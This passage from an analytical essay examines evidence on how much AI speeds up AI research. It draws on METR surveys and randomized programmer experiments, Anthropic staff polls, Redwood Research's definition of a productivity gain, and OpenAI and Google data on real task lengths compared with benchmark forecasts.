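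Part of the gap comes from the difference between doing something faster and getting more value from it. A researcher who used to make two charts in an afternoon and now makes ten is charting five times as fast, but the eight extra charts may add little to the research. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of the work. Participants estimated that the increase in value was 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and predicted it would be 2.5-fold in March 2027. METR has doubts about the size of these estimates too.

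Counting output can also overstate productivity gains. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in merged code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa calculates that researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done, assuming each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, the true gain is smaller.

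Redwood Research proposes a stricter definition of a productivity gain. AI provides a fourfold gain if Anthropic would be equally happy to give it up entirely in exchange for all its technical employees doing four hours of work in every hour, including time spent in meetings, thinking and writing. Few employees are likely to have had this comparison in mind when they answered a quick poll. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI provided a fourfold gain by this definition.

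Even a real gain of this kind raises the company's overall pace by less, because research also needs chips for experiments. The next table applies Davidson and Houlden's square-root rule to labour and keeps the half of AI progress that comes from chips at its usual rate. They did not make this calculation.

| Labour speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
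|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Lower figure for value in METR's survey | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Upper figure in the survey; Kwa's minimum | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic's engineers on Mythos Preview | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | Anthropic's staff on Mythos 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | Anthropic's staff on its best internal model | 3.5 | 2.2 |

A 12-fold gain for every researcher would only about double the company's pace, which is close to METR's estimate. The Slack polls therefore conflict with that estimate less than they first seem to. This doesn't confirm the polls, because the result depends on a rough rule for how labour and chips combine. The survey figures imply an overall speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.2 times, so the estimated speed-up depends heavily on which self-reports are right.

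The number of agents is an even worse measure of research speed. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint. If each had contributed as much as a human researcher, Anthropic's pace would have risen far more than METR's highest estimate. Agents often wait for experiments or for people to check their work, and many probably do small jobs that a researcher would not have bothered with.

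### Experiments with programmers

METR has tested self-reports by randomly deciding whether programmers could use AI on each task. In the first experiment, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24% before they started, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%, according to the paper's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes.

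The result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their projects very well, so it doesn't show how much AI helps at Anthropic now. But even right after doing the work, the developers were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust a quick poll of staff.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help.

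| Experiment | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not join the study because it required them to do about half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one.

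Some other problems are harder to correct. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which also discouraged people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long each task took. Others said that AI changed which tasks they chose to do or how good the finished work was. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and ones in which each developer uses AI for everything or not at all. But the more useful AI becomes, the fewer people will agree to work without it, so this kind of evidence may get weaker as the question becomes more important.

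Neither experiment covers other parts of AI research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. An 18% cut in time makes a programmer about 1.2 times as fast. According to the table above, a labour speed-up of that size would raise a company's overall pace by less than 5%. The experiments are therefore consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic only if Anthropic has gained far more than the open-source developers METR studied, because of better models, more chips, different work, or all of these.

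### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam bases his case against benchmarks on data that OpenAI published in September 2026. The data showed AI's monthly success rate, from January to July, on OpenAI staff's own tasks of different lengths. OpenAI extended the series in November, adding detail and revising the method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon.

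Of these tasks, AI succeeded 80% of the time on those about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to 16 minutes to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the tools the AI used. He compares this with about 4 hours for Mythos Preview at the same success rate on METR's benchmark. He estimates from index scores that OpenAI's models should have managed tasks 33 times as long as they did in practice, and Google's 41 times as long. *AI 2027* overestimated the real task length more than 100-fold.

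Naam recognises that the *AI 2027* forecasters expected some gap, because the benchmark measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. But a 33-fold gap is much larger than that, and he says it is growing.

Whether the gap between predicted and real task lengths is growing matters more for future intervals than its size. Among the models METR tested, each doubling of the task length at 80% success corresponded to about five more points on the index. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, which is roughly one generation. If the gap stayed at that size, AI would reach each level of real ability about one generation later than the benchmarks suggest, but new generations would arrive just as often. If real task lengths are growing much more slowly than the benchmarks predict, as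 Naam finds for OpenAI from June to October, a generation measured by useful work takes longer than one measured by points.

Using an 80% success rate makes the size of the gap very sensitive to tasks that no AI could complete. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of well-defined 4-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour ones, with success falling smoothly as tasks get longer. The table shows what happens if some tasks are impossible regardless of length, because the request is unclear or a tool is broken.

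| Share of tasks that are impossible | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours |
| 15% | 1 hour |
| 18% | 24 minutes |
| 19% | 12 minutes |
| 20% | None |

A model with the same ability could look 10 or 20 times worse just because staff gave it a few more impossible tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says uncertainty about it doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But near 20%, a small error in the adjustment would change the result a lot.

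A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain slow growth, because the measured length would still double in every row of the table except the last if the model became twice as capable. The share would have to rise over time. That could happen if employees gave AI vaguer and more ambitious work as it improved, much as METR's developers changed the tasks they chose. In the example, if the share rose from 10% to 18% while the model became able to handle well-defined tasks four times as long, the measured length would fall from 2 hours to about 1.6. It is hard to know whether this happened without figures on how the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed.

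The impossible tasks could also reasonably be left in, because they slow a company down however capable the AI is. Someone has to clarify an unclear request or repair a broken tool before the research can continue. If a fifth of research work needed this kind of help, and people provided it no faster than before, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up of research labour to a factor of five.

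METR accepts part of Naam's criticism, listing the index's focus on easily checked tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But it also lists evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects. The two errors could apply to different kinds of work.

The two sides also focus on different companies. METR's strongest result is for Anthropic, while Naam relies mostly on OpenAI, which in November reported only a small rise in its own rate of progress. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's, and calls for companies to compete on transparency. If five index points still correspond to a doubling of task length, Anthropic's old rate of 15 points a year implies a doubling about every four months, and its recent rate of 29 implies one about every two months. Monthly success rates on Anthropic's real tasks would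 be a fairly direct test of whether the work its models can do is growing anywhere near that fast.
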